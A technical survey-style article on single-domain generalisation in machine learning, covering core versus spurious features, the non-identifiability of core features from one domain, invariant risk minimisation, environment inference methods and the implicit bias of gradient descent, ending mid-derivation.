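# Single-domain generalisation: learning from one source domain without relying on its spurious features

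## The problem of learning from a single domain

Single-domain generalisation (SDG) is the problem of training a machine-learning model on labelled data from one source so that it performs well on data from sources not used in training. For example, a hospital might have thousands of labelled chest X-rays from its own scanners and none from anywhere else, but want a classifier that also works at other hospitals. The source can also be a camera, a city or a style of drawing. Most of the research is on classifying images.

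A model learns whatever patterns in its training data predict the label, and some of those patterns are specific to that source. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such patterns, cites pneumonia detectors that relied on metal tokens visible in scans from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. Data from a single source give little or no indication of which patterns will hold in other domains.

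### Domains and ordinary training

*Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. For a photograph, $X$ is the array of pixel values and $Y$ is the class of the object. Since $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, two domains can differ in how often each input occurs, in how labels depend on inputs, or in both. If only $P(X)$ differs, the change is a covariate shift. For example, sketches look different from photographs, but a dog has the same label in both. Papers on invariance call a domain an environment.

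The model learns from data in a source domain, with distribution $P^S$, and has to work on unseen target domains, each with a distribution $P^T$. Source and target domains share their labels; *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026), for instance, assumes the same number of classes in each.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Let $f$ be a predictor and $\ell(f(x),y)$ a loss that measures how wrong its output is on one example. The risk of $f$ in a domain is its expected loss there, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)]$. Nobody can compute this exactly, because the distribution is known only through a sample, so ERM minimises the average over the $n$ training examples:

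$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The justification for empirical risk minimisation (ERM) assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. When they come from a different distribution, that justification no longer applies, and nothing in the ERM objective distinguishes features that will remain predictive from those that will not. Researchers still use ERM as the baseline for every single-domain generalisation method.

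### Core and spurious features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) makes the distinction exact with a toy dataset built from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The researchers labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They coloured each image red if the resulting label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colours with probability $p$. They set $p$ to 0.2 and 0.1 in two training domains and to 0.9 in a test domain.

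The shape of the digit therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every domain. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. For these coloured digits, shape is the core feature and colour is the spurious one.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines a feature as stable if the distribution of the label given that feature, $P(Y\mid\text{feature})$, is the same in every domain, and as unstable if that distribution varies between domains. Stable features are often called "core", "invariant" or "causal", and unstable features that predict the label in the source are often called "spurious".

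Suppose the only training data come from the domain with 90% agreement. A rule that uses only colour is right on 90% of the images, and a rule that uses only shape is right on 75%. Combining the two cues is no more accurate than using colour alone. The colour is right and the shape wrong with probability $0.9\times0.25=0.225$, and the reverse happens with probability $0.1\times0.75=0.075$, so the colour is right in three quarters of the cases where they disagree. The most accurate rule in the source domain therefore always follows the colour, but it does badly in the test domain, where it is right on 10% of the images while the shape rule is still right on 75%.

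Whether a feature is core depends on which domains are considered. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in every domain where the classifier would ever be used, colour would be a core feature too, and a better one than shape. A useful core feature must also carry information about the label, because stability alone is not enough. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, a predictor that uses no features is perfectly invariant and almost useless.

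In the sense needed for SDG, a spurious feature predicts the label in the source domain, often very well. Arjovsky and colleagues informally describe a correlation as spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Statisticians also use the word for correlations without causation, while Jiang and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label.

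### Features that vary by domain

A feature that looks peculiar to the source may still be useful in a new domain, so it isn't necessarily spurious. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*, call a feature domain-specific if its own distribution changes from domain to domain. Their example is telling dogs from fish, given sketches and photographs. The photographs have backgrounds, a house behind the dog or the ocean around the fish, and the sketches have none. A method that keeps only what the two domains share discards the background, even though the ocean would probably still suggest a fish in a new set of photographs. Bui and colleagues want to keep such features, though they concede that nothing guarantees their relevance to a target domain.

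Their definition concerns how often a feature takes each value, and says nothing directly about how the feature relates to the label. These can come apart in both directions. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small regression problem in which

$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1),$$

and $\sigma^2$ differs between domains. The spread of $X_1$ changes with the domain, so $X_1$ is domain-specific. Still, the best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ is $X_1$ itself in all of them. (The noise around that prediction does vary; Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the expected label stay the same.) Predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ calls for a slope of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$, which is different in each domain, and this makes $X_2$ spurious.

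The coloured digits show the opposite case, because their spurious feature, colour, is not domain-specific. The two labels are about equally common, so roughly half the images are red and half green in every domain. A method that searched for features with matching distributions would therefore keep colour. Bui and colleagues define domain-invariant features for covariate shift, where $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed, and the coloured digits break that condition.

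### The formal objective

In SDG the learner receives one training set, $D^S=\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$, whose examples all come from $P^S$. There is also a collection of unknown target domains $T_1,\dots,T_k$, each with a distribution different from $P^S$. Enomoto (2025), in *Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization*, writes the aim as low expected risk over the targets, which for equally weighted targets is

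$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}R^{T_j}(f).$$

Arjovsky and colleagues use the worst case instead, $\min_f \max_j R^{T_j}(f)$, and Zhou and colleagues report that both measures are common. The choice of measure can change which rule scores better. For example, suppose there are ten target domains of coloured digits, and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in nine of them and 10% of the time in the other. The colour rule averages 82% accuracy across the ten domains and the shape rule 75%, but in the worst domain colour scores 10% and shape 75%.

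The target distribution is inaccessible during training, so methods cannot use target data to align, calibrate or adapt the model (*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, 2026). Every method must therefore assume something about how targets may differ from the source. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) makes this point about domain generalisation as a whole, and methods with only one source depend more on this assumption.

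### Neighbouring problems and the origin of the setting

Domain adaptation also deals with changing distributions but, unlike SDG, it lets the learner use data from the target domain. The learner typically has labelled source data and unlabelled or partly labelled target data, which is a large advantage. For example, the method in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* uses unlabelled target images to relearn how a spurious feature relates to the label in the new domain. If the relationship between colour and label has reversed, the model can learn the new relationship and use colour to make predictions again.

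Multi-source domain generalisation also withholds the target domain, but it provides several labelled source domains and usually identifies the domain each example came from. The learner can use differences between the domains to find unreliable cues. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two sets of photographs from different countries, with 80% of the cows in green pastures in one set and 90% in the other. The difference shows that pasture is an unreliable cue. With only one set, a learner would find a strong correlation between cows and pasture but could not check whether it changes across domains.

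*Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) reviews a theoretical bound on how far a classifier's average error on its training domains can differ from its average error over all possible domains. The bound applies to a class of kernel methods and assumes that every domain comes from one common distribution over domains. With $M$ training domains of $n$ examples each, some terms of the bound shrink only as $1/\sqrt{M}$, so more examples from a single domain do not reduce them. An upper bound cannot prove that one domain is too few, but this one suggests that extra data from the same hospital are a poor substitute for data from a second hospital.

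Researchers studied the multi-source problem before the single-source one. According to Zhou and colleagues, Blanchard and colleagues formally introduced domain generalisation in 2011, motivated by the medical task of classifying cells in blood samples, where the data vary from patient to patient. Muandet and colleagues later coined the term "domain generalisation".

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, restricted training to one source domain for practical reasons. Collecting data from many populations is expensive. For a robot's vision system, for example, each combination of robot, camera and surroundings is a new target, and it may become known only after deployment. They trained on altered source images, aiming for good performance on every distribution within a set distance of the source.

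Two years later, Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020) gave the problem its current name in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* and described it as important and "seldom studied". They cited privacy, in addition to cost, as a reason a second source may be unavailable. Their method also generates altered source data, but pushes it further from the originals.

### Benchmarks and backbones

Qiao and colleagues trained on the first 10,000 images of the MNIST training set and tested on four other digit collections, a protocol known as Digits. The other common benchmarks come from multi-source research. Researchers adapt them to SDG by training on one domain and testing on the rest, as *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLM for Domain Generalization* (2026) does with the four domains of Office-Home. Using each of the four domains as the source in turn gives twelve source–target pairs. The usual multi-source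 protocol trains on three of the four and tests on the one left out, so scores from the two protocols are not comparable, even on the same dataset. The sizes below come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, except for the Digits row.

| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | MNIST as source; MNIST-M (MNIST over colour patches), SVHN (house numbers), SYN (synthetic) and USPS (handwritten zip codes) as targets | 10 | 10,000 for training | Font, stroke colour, background |
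| PACS | Photo, art, cartoon, sketch | 7 | 9,991 | Style |
| VLCS | Four photo collections: VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101, SUN09 | 5 | 10,729 | Scene and viewpoint |
| Office-Home | Art, clipart, product, real | 65 | 15,588 | Style |
| TerraIncognita | Wildlife camera traps at four locations | 10 | 24,788 | Location |
| DomainNet | Clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 345 | 586,575 | Style |

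None of these six works like the coloured digits, where the domain changes the relation between image and label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that in the other datasets of their collection, which include the last five rows of the table, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label an image should have. The coloured digits are also artificial, so their makers know in advance which feature will generalise. A method that converted every image to greyscale would solve them without showing that it could ignore spurious features elsewhere. Nobody has a list of the core features for a photograph in VLCS, so the only test is accuracy on the other domains. A good score on PACS is thus evidence that a model copes with a change of style, but only indirect evidence that it ignores spurious features.

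Most SDG models consist of a backbone, which turns an image into numerical features, and a classifier, which turns those features into a class. Pretraining means training the backbone on other data, usually a much larger set, before source training begins. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, for example, fine-tune ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Recent work often uses a backbone from CLIP, a family of models pretrained on pairs of images and captions from the web. When the backbone is pretrained, "single domain" describes only the labelled data used in source training. CLIP's pretraining data very probably includes sketches, cartoons and paintings, even when the source domain is the photographs of PACS.

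## Why one domain cannot reveal which features are core

The makers of the coloured digits knew in advance that shape was core, but a learner with one domain lacks that information. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that it cannot work out which features are core from inputs and labels alone, however many examples it has.

### Two explanations for the same data

Their example has a binary label $Y$ and two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which can stand for a digit's shape and its colour. Lin and colleagues mix two domains to produce the data, but one domain is enough to make the point. Suppose that in the source domain the two labels are equally common, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour agrees with it 85% of the time. Suppose also that, for a given label, the two features go wrong independently of each other. Two different processes could produce these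 data:

- If shape is core, a coin toss decides the shape, the label copies the shape with probability 0.75, and the colour copies the label with probability 0.85. The 0.75 holds in every domain, the 0.85 only in this one.
- If colour is core, a coin toss decides the colour, the label copies the colour with probability 0.85, and the shape copies the label with probability 0.75. Now the 0.85 holds in every domain and the 0.75 only in this one.

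| What agrees with the label | If shape is core | If colour is core | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

The two processes give the same four probabilities. A larger sample would estimate these numbers more precisely, but it would not favour either process.

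The processes come apart only in a new domain. Take a target in which the core feature is as reliable as before and the spurious one agrees with the label just 10% of the time:

| Rule | Source | Target if shape is core | Target if colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Follow colour | 85% | 10% | 85% |
| Follow both when they agree, otherwise toss a coin | 80% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
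| Ignore both and guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it must respond the same way. ERM predicts from colour, the most accurate rule in the source, and scores either 85% or 10%, depending on the target. The compromise in the third row does worse than guessing in both targets, because when shape and colour agree there, they are usually both wrong.

### What a second domain adds

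With two labelled domains, the learner can use the same clue as with the cows and pastures. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both, colour must be the spurious feature. If colour were core, it would agree 85% of the time in both domains, and shape might agree 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

The learner needs to know which domain each example came from. If the two domains are merged in equal parts, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, and the four probabilities are again those in the first table. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers often destroy this information. For example, MNIST's digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

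Even with two domains, concluding which features are core requires assuming that whatever stayed constant between them will stay constant elsewhere. Data from two hospitals with the same brand of scanner would not reveal that a feature depends on the brand.

### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this example. They use structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. The direct causes of the label are the core features, $X_v$, and the rest are spurious features, $X_s$. They assume that the input preserves all the information in both sets of features. In Theorem 1, they show that if such a model generates a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ with $P(X_s,Y)\neq 0$, then another model generates the same distribution but has different core features, at least some of which were spurious in the original.

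The proof relies on the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in any order:

$$P(X_v,X_s,Y)=P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s).$$

The right-hand side describes how to generate the data in reverse order, drawing the old spurious features first, then a label that depends on them, and then the old core features. Each step only requires applying a suitable function to a random number between 0 and 1. If there are several core features, the construction swaps just one of them with the spurious features.

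The theorem is about the distribution itself, so it holds even with unlimited data. Lin and colleagues state it for data pooled from several domains without domain labels, but the argument uses only $P(X,Y)$, so it also applies to one domain. The rival model need not be plausible, since its functions can be arbitrarily strange. A learner that ruled out strange functions in advance might choose between the two models, but it would be relying on an assumption about the world that the data could not confirm.

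Some tasks are also easier than the example. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that ERM does well on many image datasets because people label the images by looking at them, in much the same way across domains. If an animal's shape always determines its label and the background predicts it correctly only 90% of the time, the best rule in the source domain uses shape, and ERM has a good chance of finding it. But if a spurious feature also predicts the source labels perfectly or almost perfectly, which feature the model relies on depends on the network, and networks tend to rely on simple features.

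### Invariant risk minimisation with one domain

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the comparison between domains into a training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). They write the backbone, or representation, as $\Phi$ and the classifier as $w$. IRM looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in all training domains at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

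Suppose $\Phi$ passes on only the colour, and the loss is cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities. The best classifier gives the label that matches the colour a probability of 0.8 in one training domain and 0.9 in the other. No single classifier can do both, so colour violates the constraint. If $\Phi$ passes on only the shape, the best probability is 0.75 in both domains, and the constraint holds. (With plain accuracy as the loss, colour would pass too, because "follow the colour" is the best rule in each domain.)

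The constraint is hard to optimise directly. The practical version replaces it with a penalty that measures how much the loss in each domain could improve if the model's output were multiplied by a constant:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 .$$

When trained on both source domains of the coloured digits, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test domain and ERM reached 17.1%. A model given only greyscale images reached 73.0%.

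With one domain, the constraint has no effect. Let $(\hat\Phi,\hat w)$ be any ERM solution, that is, a pair with the lowest possible source risk. No other classifier $\bar w$ can do better on the same features, so

$$R^S(\hat w\circ\hat\Phi)\le R^S(\bar w\circ\hat\Phi)\quad\text{for every }\bar w,$$

and this is exactly what the constraint demands. Since a constraint cannot make the minimum risk any lower, every ERM solution is also an IRM solution, including the one that follows colour. The penalty disappears too, because at the lowest risk no rescaling of the output can improve the loss.

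Randomly splitting the source data in two does not help identify the core features. As Arjovsky and colleagues note, both halves follow the same distribution, so every feature looks stable across them, apart from sampling noise.

### How many domains are enough

Two domains are enough for the coloured digits because colour is their only spurious feature. Real images have many spurious features, which can combine. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many domains IRM needs in a simple model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core features have a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every domain. There are $d_s$ spurious features, whose mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the domain $e$. The learner observes a mixture of these features and has unlimited data from each of $E$ domains.

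If the mixture is linear, the best IRM solution uses only core features if and only if $E>d_s$, leaving aside degenerate cases. With fewer domains, the spurious features can combine into one that looks stable. The learner can look for a direction $p$ among them with

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training domain } e,$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is a constant. This is a system of $E$ equations in $d_s$ unknowns, and when $E\le d_s$ and the means are linearly independent, it has a solution. The best weight on that combined feature is $2\tilde\mu$ in every training domain, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. It also improves the predictions, so IRM prefers a model that includes it. A single domain always falls on the wrong side of this threshold if there is even one spurious feature.

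Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that the resulting error can be large. When the spurious features are predictive enough, a model that uses only them can satisfy the constraint and beat the best core-only model in the training domains. For non-linear mixtures, they construct a model that matches the best core-only model on nearly all the training data and has a penalty close to zero. In domains far enough from the training domains, this model behaves like ERM, and it gets almost everything wrong if the spurious relation reverses strongly enough there.

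These results apply to IRM and similar objectives, and other algorithms can need fewer domains if they assume more. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the covariance of the spurious features varies randomly across domains. Its algorithm works in rounds, each with a fresh batch of domains, and each round keeps only the largest set of feature directions whose covariances, given the label, match across the batch. Spurious directions might match in one batch by coincidence, but they are unlikely to keep doing so. The number of domains required grows only with the logarithm of $d_s$, whereas ERM and IRM can still fail under the same conditions when $E\le d_s$.

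Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, get the number down to two. In the linear model, the covariance of the inputs within a class is the sum of a core part, which is the same everywhere, and a spurious part, which scales with $\sigma_e^2$. Subtracting the covariance in one domain from that in another cancels the core part:

$$\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2=(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top,$$

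where $B$ is the matrix that mixes the spurious features into the input. The directions in which this difference is zero isolate the core features. The method fails if the two variances are equal.

| Method | Domains needed | Condition on the spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| IRM (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | More than $d_s$ | Means and variances differ in a non-degenerate way |
| Iterative feature matching (Chen and colleagues) | On the order of $\log d_s$ | Covariances contain random variation |
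| Subspace recovery from means, $k$ classes (Wang and colleagues) | $\lceil d_s/k\rceil+1$ | Each class and domain adds new information |
| Subspace recovery from covariances (Wang and colleagues) | 2 | Variances differ between two domains |

All four guarantees assume a linear mixture, unlimited data in each domain and known domain labels, so they do not apply directly to raw pixels. None of them covers learning from a single domain. The guarantee in the third row requires at least two domains, however many classes there are. Wang and colleagues say two is the minimum possible because core and spurious features cannot be distinguished using only one.

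### Diversity matters as well as number

Ten hospitals with the same equipment may be less informative than two with different equipment. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this with a quantity $\gamma$. For an example with core features $x$, let $\mu_{e,j}(x)$ be the average value of spurious feature $j$ in domain $e$. Then

$$\Delta_j(x)=\max_e\mu_{e,j}(x)-\min_e\mu_{e,j}(x),\qquad \gamma=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j\Delta_j(X_{\text{core}})^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

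Roughly, $\gamma$ is the largest shift in any spurious feature between domains, for examples with the same core features. With one domain, the maximum and minimum over domains are equal, so $\gamma=0$.

Most of their analysis concerns a linear model with Gaussian noise, in which domains differ only in how strongly the label influences each spurious feature. If those strengths are the same in all domains, the core features are unidentifiable whatever the sample size. Otherwise, the number of examples needed from each domain is proportional to

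$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of core features and $|\mathcal E|$ the number of domains. With fewer than half the critical number of examples, no method can reliably find the core features. With more than twice that number, the error of a suitable method shrinks as the sample grows. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data required.

This $1/\gamma^2$ rule holds only if the domains differ in every spurious direction, by an amount that scales with $\gamma$. The domains must therefore outnumber the $d-k$ spurious dimensions, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found for IRM.

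Zhou and colleagues then tried to pick out the core features in synthetic data. As $\gamma$ rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of core features among those selected rose from 0.20 to 1.00. By default, 4 of the 20 features were core, so random selection would also average 0.20, and the method had apparently learned nothing at $\gamma = 0.1$. In a separate test, increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 0.70 to 1.00. The two tests started from different baselines, so they do not show which change helps more. The experiments also used four domains by default, far fewer than the 17 that the $1/\gamma^2$ rule would require with 16 spurious features, so they support the general claim about diversity more than the exact formula.

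For the coloured digits, $\gamma$ is the difference between training domains in how often the colour disagrees with the label, which is a proxy for the formal quantity. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.8 improved IRM's accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 61% to 84%. ERM also improved, from 54% to 76%, although it does not use domain labels. A likely reason is that a difference of 0.8 is possible only if the colour disagrees with the label at least 80% of the time in one training domain. Most images in that domain are counterexamples, in which the spurious feature indicates the wrong label, and these help any method.

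Even when diversity makes the core features identifiable, it may not be enough to find them in practice. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data. If a certain computational hardness assumption is true, no efficient algorithm can solve them with the same amount of data. In their synthetic tests, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

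### Looking for hidden groups in one dataset

A single dataset might contain hidden groups that could serve as domains. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) proposed EIIL, which tries to find them. It trains an ordinary ERM model as a reference, then gives each training example a probability of belonging to one of two groups. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes the aim as finding groups that violate the invariance principle as much as possible. Finally, EIIL runs IRM, or a similar method, as if the groups were real domains.

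In the example with 75% and 85% agreement, splitting the data can go wrong because the feature IRM would keep depends on the split. If the data is split by whether the colour matches the label, colour is right 100% of the time in one group and never in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both, so IRM would keep shape. If the data is split by whether the shape matches the label, shape is always right in one group and never in the other, while colour is right 85% of the time in both, so IRM would keep colour.

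EIIL chooses between such splits according to the features its reference model uses. ERM relies on the most predictive feature, so in this example EIIL in effect treats that feature as spurious. Creager and colleagues recognised this dependence, and in a follow-up experiment they found that EIIL discovers useful groups only when the reference model has "the *incorrect* inductive bias", meaning it focuses on the spurious feature.

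*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar idea without forming groups. It trains two networks together. One network's loss amplifies whatever it learns early in training, to make it rely on the easy, supposedly spurious feature. The other network gives more weight to the examples that this biased network predicts poorly. If the biased network has picked up the spurious feature, those examples are the counterexamples to that feature.

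Lin and colleagues tested both methods on the coloured digits and on a mirrored version, in which the label depends on the colour and the shape is spurious. In the test domain of each version, the spurious feature matched the label 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Uses domain labels | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
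| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the core feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Every method without domain labels failed on one of the two versions, except the model given only the core feature. EIIL relied on shape both times, while ERM and learning from failure relied mostly on colour. ERM's training accuracy did not reveal which version it would fail on, since it was 86.4% on one training set and 86.3% on the other. EIIL therefore does well on the usual coloured digits because its assumption happens to match the dataset. The same doubt applies to *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023), which reports that EIIL makes invariant learning possible from a single domain of coloured digits.

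Another experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how EIIL's accuracy depends on the relative reliability of the core and spurious features. They generated data in which the core feature predicted the label correctly either 80% or 90% of the time, and varied how reliable the spurious feature was in training. EIIL's average test accuracy was 38% when the spurious feature was about five percentage points less reliable than the core one, 51% when the two were about equally reliable, and 70% when the spurious feature was about 15 points more reliable. A user with data from only one domain cannot tell which of these cases applies.

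### What can break the tie

Some single-source datasets come with extra information about each example, such as when or where someone collected it. ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, forms groups from such an auxiliary variable $Z$ alone, without looking at the label. It searches for the grouping $\rho(Z)$ under which the current features look least stable, and trains the model to use features that stay stable even then. Lin and colleagues prove that, in their setting, this identifies the core features only if $Z$ meets two conditions:

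- Once the core features are known, the group must say nothing more about the label: $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$ for every possible grouping, where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty.
- For each spurious feature, at least one grouping must expose a change in its relation to the label.

EIIL can break the first condition because its groups may depend on the label. When examples are split by whether shape matches the label, anyone who knows an example's group and shape can work out its label. The second condition requires variation within the source. If a hospital always used one scanner in the same way, we could learn nothing from its scan dates about features that depend on the scanner.

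When the conditions are plausible, the gains can be large. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiling in photographs of celebrities, in a dataset where smiling was spuriously correlated with gender. They withheld the gender labels from ZIN but gave it other annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore eyeglasses. In the worst test domain, ERM scored 47.6%. ZIN scored the same with one annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, while IRM scored 75.0% with the gender labels. The gain also depends on which variable ZIN uses. In classifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the target, ERM scored 58.3%, while ZIN scored 66.1% using location and 62.5% using climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower ZIN score to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

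Without a suitable auxiliary variable, the choice of core features must rest on an assumption. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) list three conditions that, given some background assumptions, would each guarantee generalisation for a model that is already optimal on its training domains. The first is that the training domains cover every combination of core and spurious features, which a single source rarely does. The second is that the representation keeps only invariant information. The third is that the model remains optimal under every transformation of the inputs that preserves the core features, which is the idea behind augmentation. They stress that nobody can verify these conditions from a limited number of training domains.

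Randomly recolouring the training digits, for example, amounts to assuming that colour is spurious. In the example where shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, recolouring would make the model follow shape. Its accuracy in the target would then be 75% if the assumption is right and 10% if it is wrong. In either case, accuracy on held-out source images with their original colours would fall from 85% to 75%.

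## Which features a network picks when several fit

When several rules classify the source examples equally well, the training loss does not distinguish between them. The rule a network learns then depends on its architecture and on gradient descent, the algorithm used to train nearly all networks. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss, and the learning rate sets the step size.

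### A two-feature example

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. In the source domain, the core feature is $x_1=y$ and the spurious feature is $x_2=3y$, so the sign of either feature always matches the label. A linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is right on every source example whenever $w_1+3w_2>0$. The weights $(1,0)$, the weights $(0,1)$ and infinitely many combinations of the two satisfy this condition.

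Gradient descent settles on one mixture. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, recall an earlier result: if a linear boundary can separate the classes, then under some conditions gradient descent on the usual losses converges to the maximum-margin classifier. Up to scale, this is the classifier with the smallest weights that give every training example a score $y(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$ of at least 1:

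$$\min_w\ w_1^2+w_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_1+3w_2\ge 1.$$

The solution is $(0.1,\,0.3)$. The spurious feature gets three times the weight of the core one only because its values are three times as large. In a target domain where its sign flips, each input is $(y,-3y)$ and the score is $0.1y-0.9y=-0.8y$, so every prediction is wrong.

If we add one counterexample per class, $(1,-3)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,3)$ with label $-1$, the weights must also satisfy $w_1-3w_2\ge1$. Adding this to the earlier constraint gives $w_1\ge1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are $(1,0)$. Two counterexamples are enough to reduce the second weight to zero, even among a million ordinary examples, because the margin depends on which points occur, not how often.

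### Why a few counterexamples often fail

Real networks often rely on spurious features even when the training data contain counterexamples. Sometimes this is because the spurious feature predicts the label more accurately in the source, as with the coloured digits. The failure is harder to explain when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failure in this case to two imbalances in the data, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

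The geometric skew arises because real examples of a class differ, and some are harder to classify than others. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a maximum-margin classifier needs larger weights as the training set grows. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the core features that fit all the training examples, and $w_{\min}$ the smallest that fit only the counterexamples. There are few counterexamples, so $w_{\min}$ is much smaller. The cheapest solution is therefore to let the spurious feature handle the majority and to add small core weights that fit the counterexamples, which comes close to memorising them. For a spurious feature with values $\pm1$, its weight satisfies

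$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}}\ \le\ w_{\text{sp}}\ \le\ \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|}-1 .$$

For example, if the ratio $\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers the score of a majority example by at least 1.2, so an example that scored 1 in training falls to $-0.2$ or below.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes a small classification problem in which a model first learned the spurious feature, then switched to the core feature to fit the minority of examples that the spurious feature got wrong. When each example also had dimensions of its own, the model used them to memorise the minority and reached zero training loss without needing the core feature. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that deep networks store such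 minority examples in particular parts of the model.

The statistical skew is a matter of time. Return to the two-feature example, and suppose that the features agree in a share $p$ of the training data and disagree in the rest. With the loss $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$, the two groups pull the spurious weight in opposite directions, and the pulls balance when

$$p\,e^{-(w_1+3w_2)}=(1-p)\,e^{-(w_1-3w_2)},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 3w_2=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

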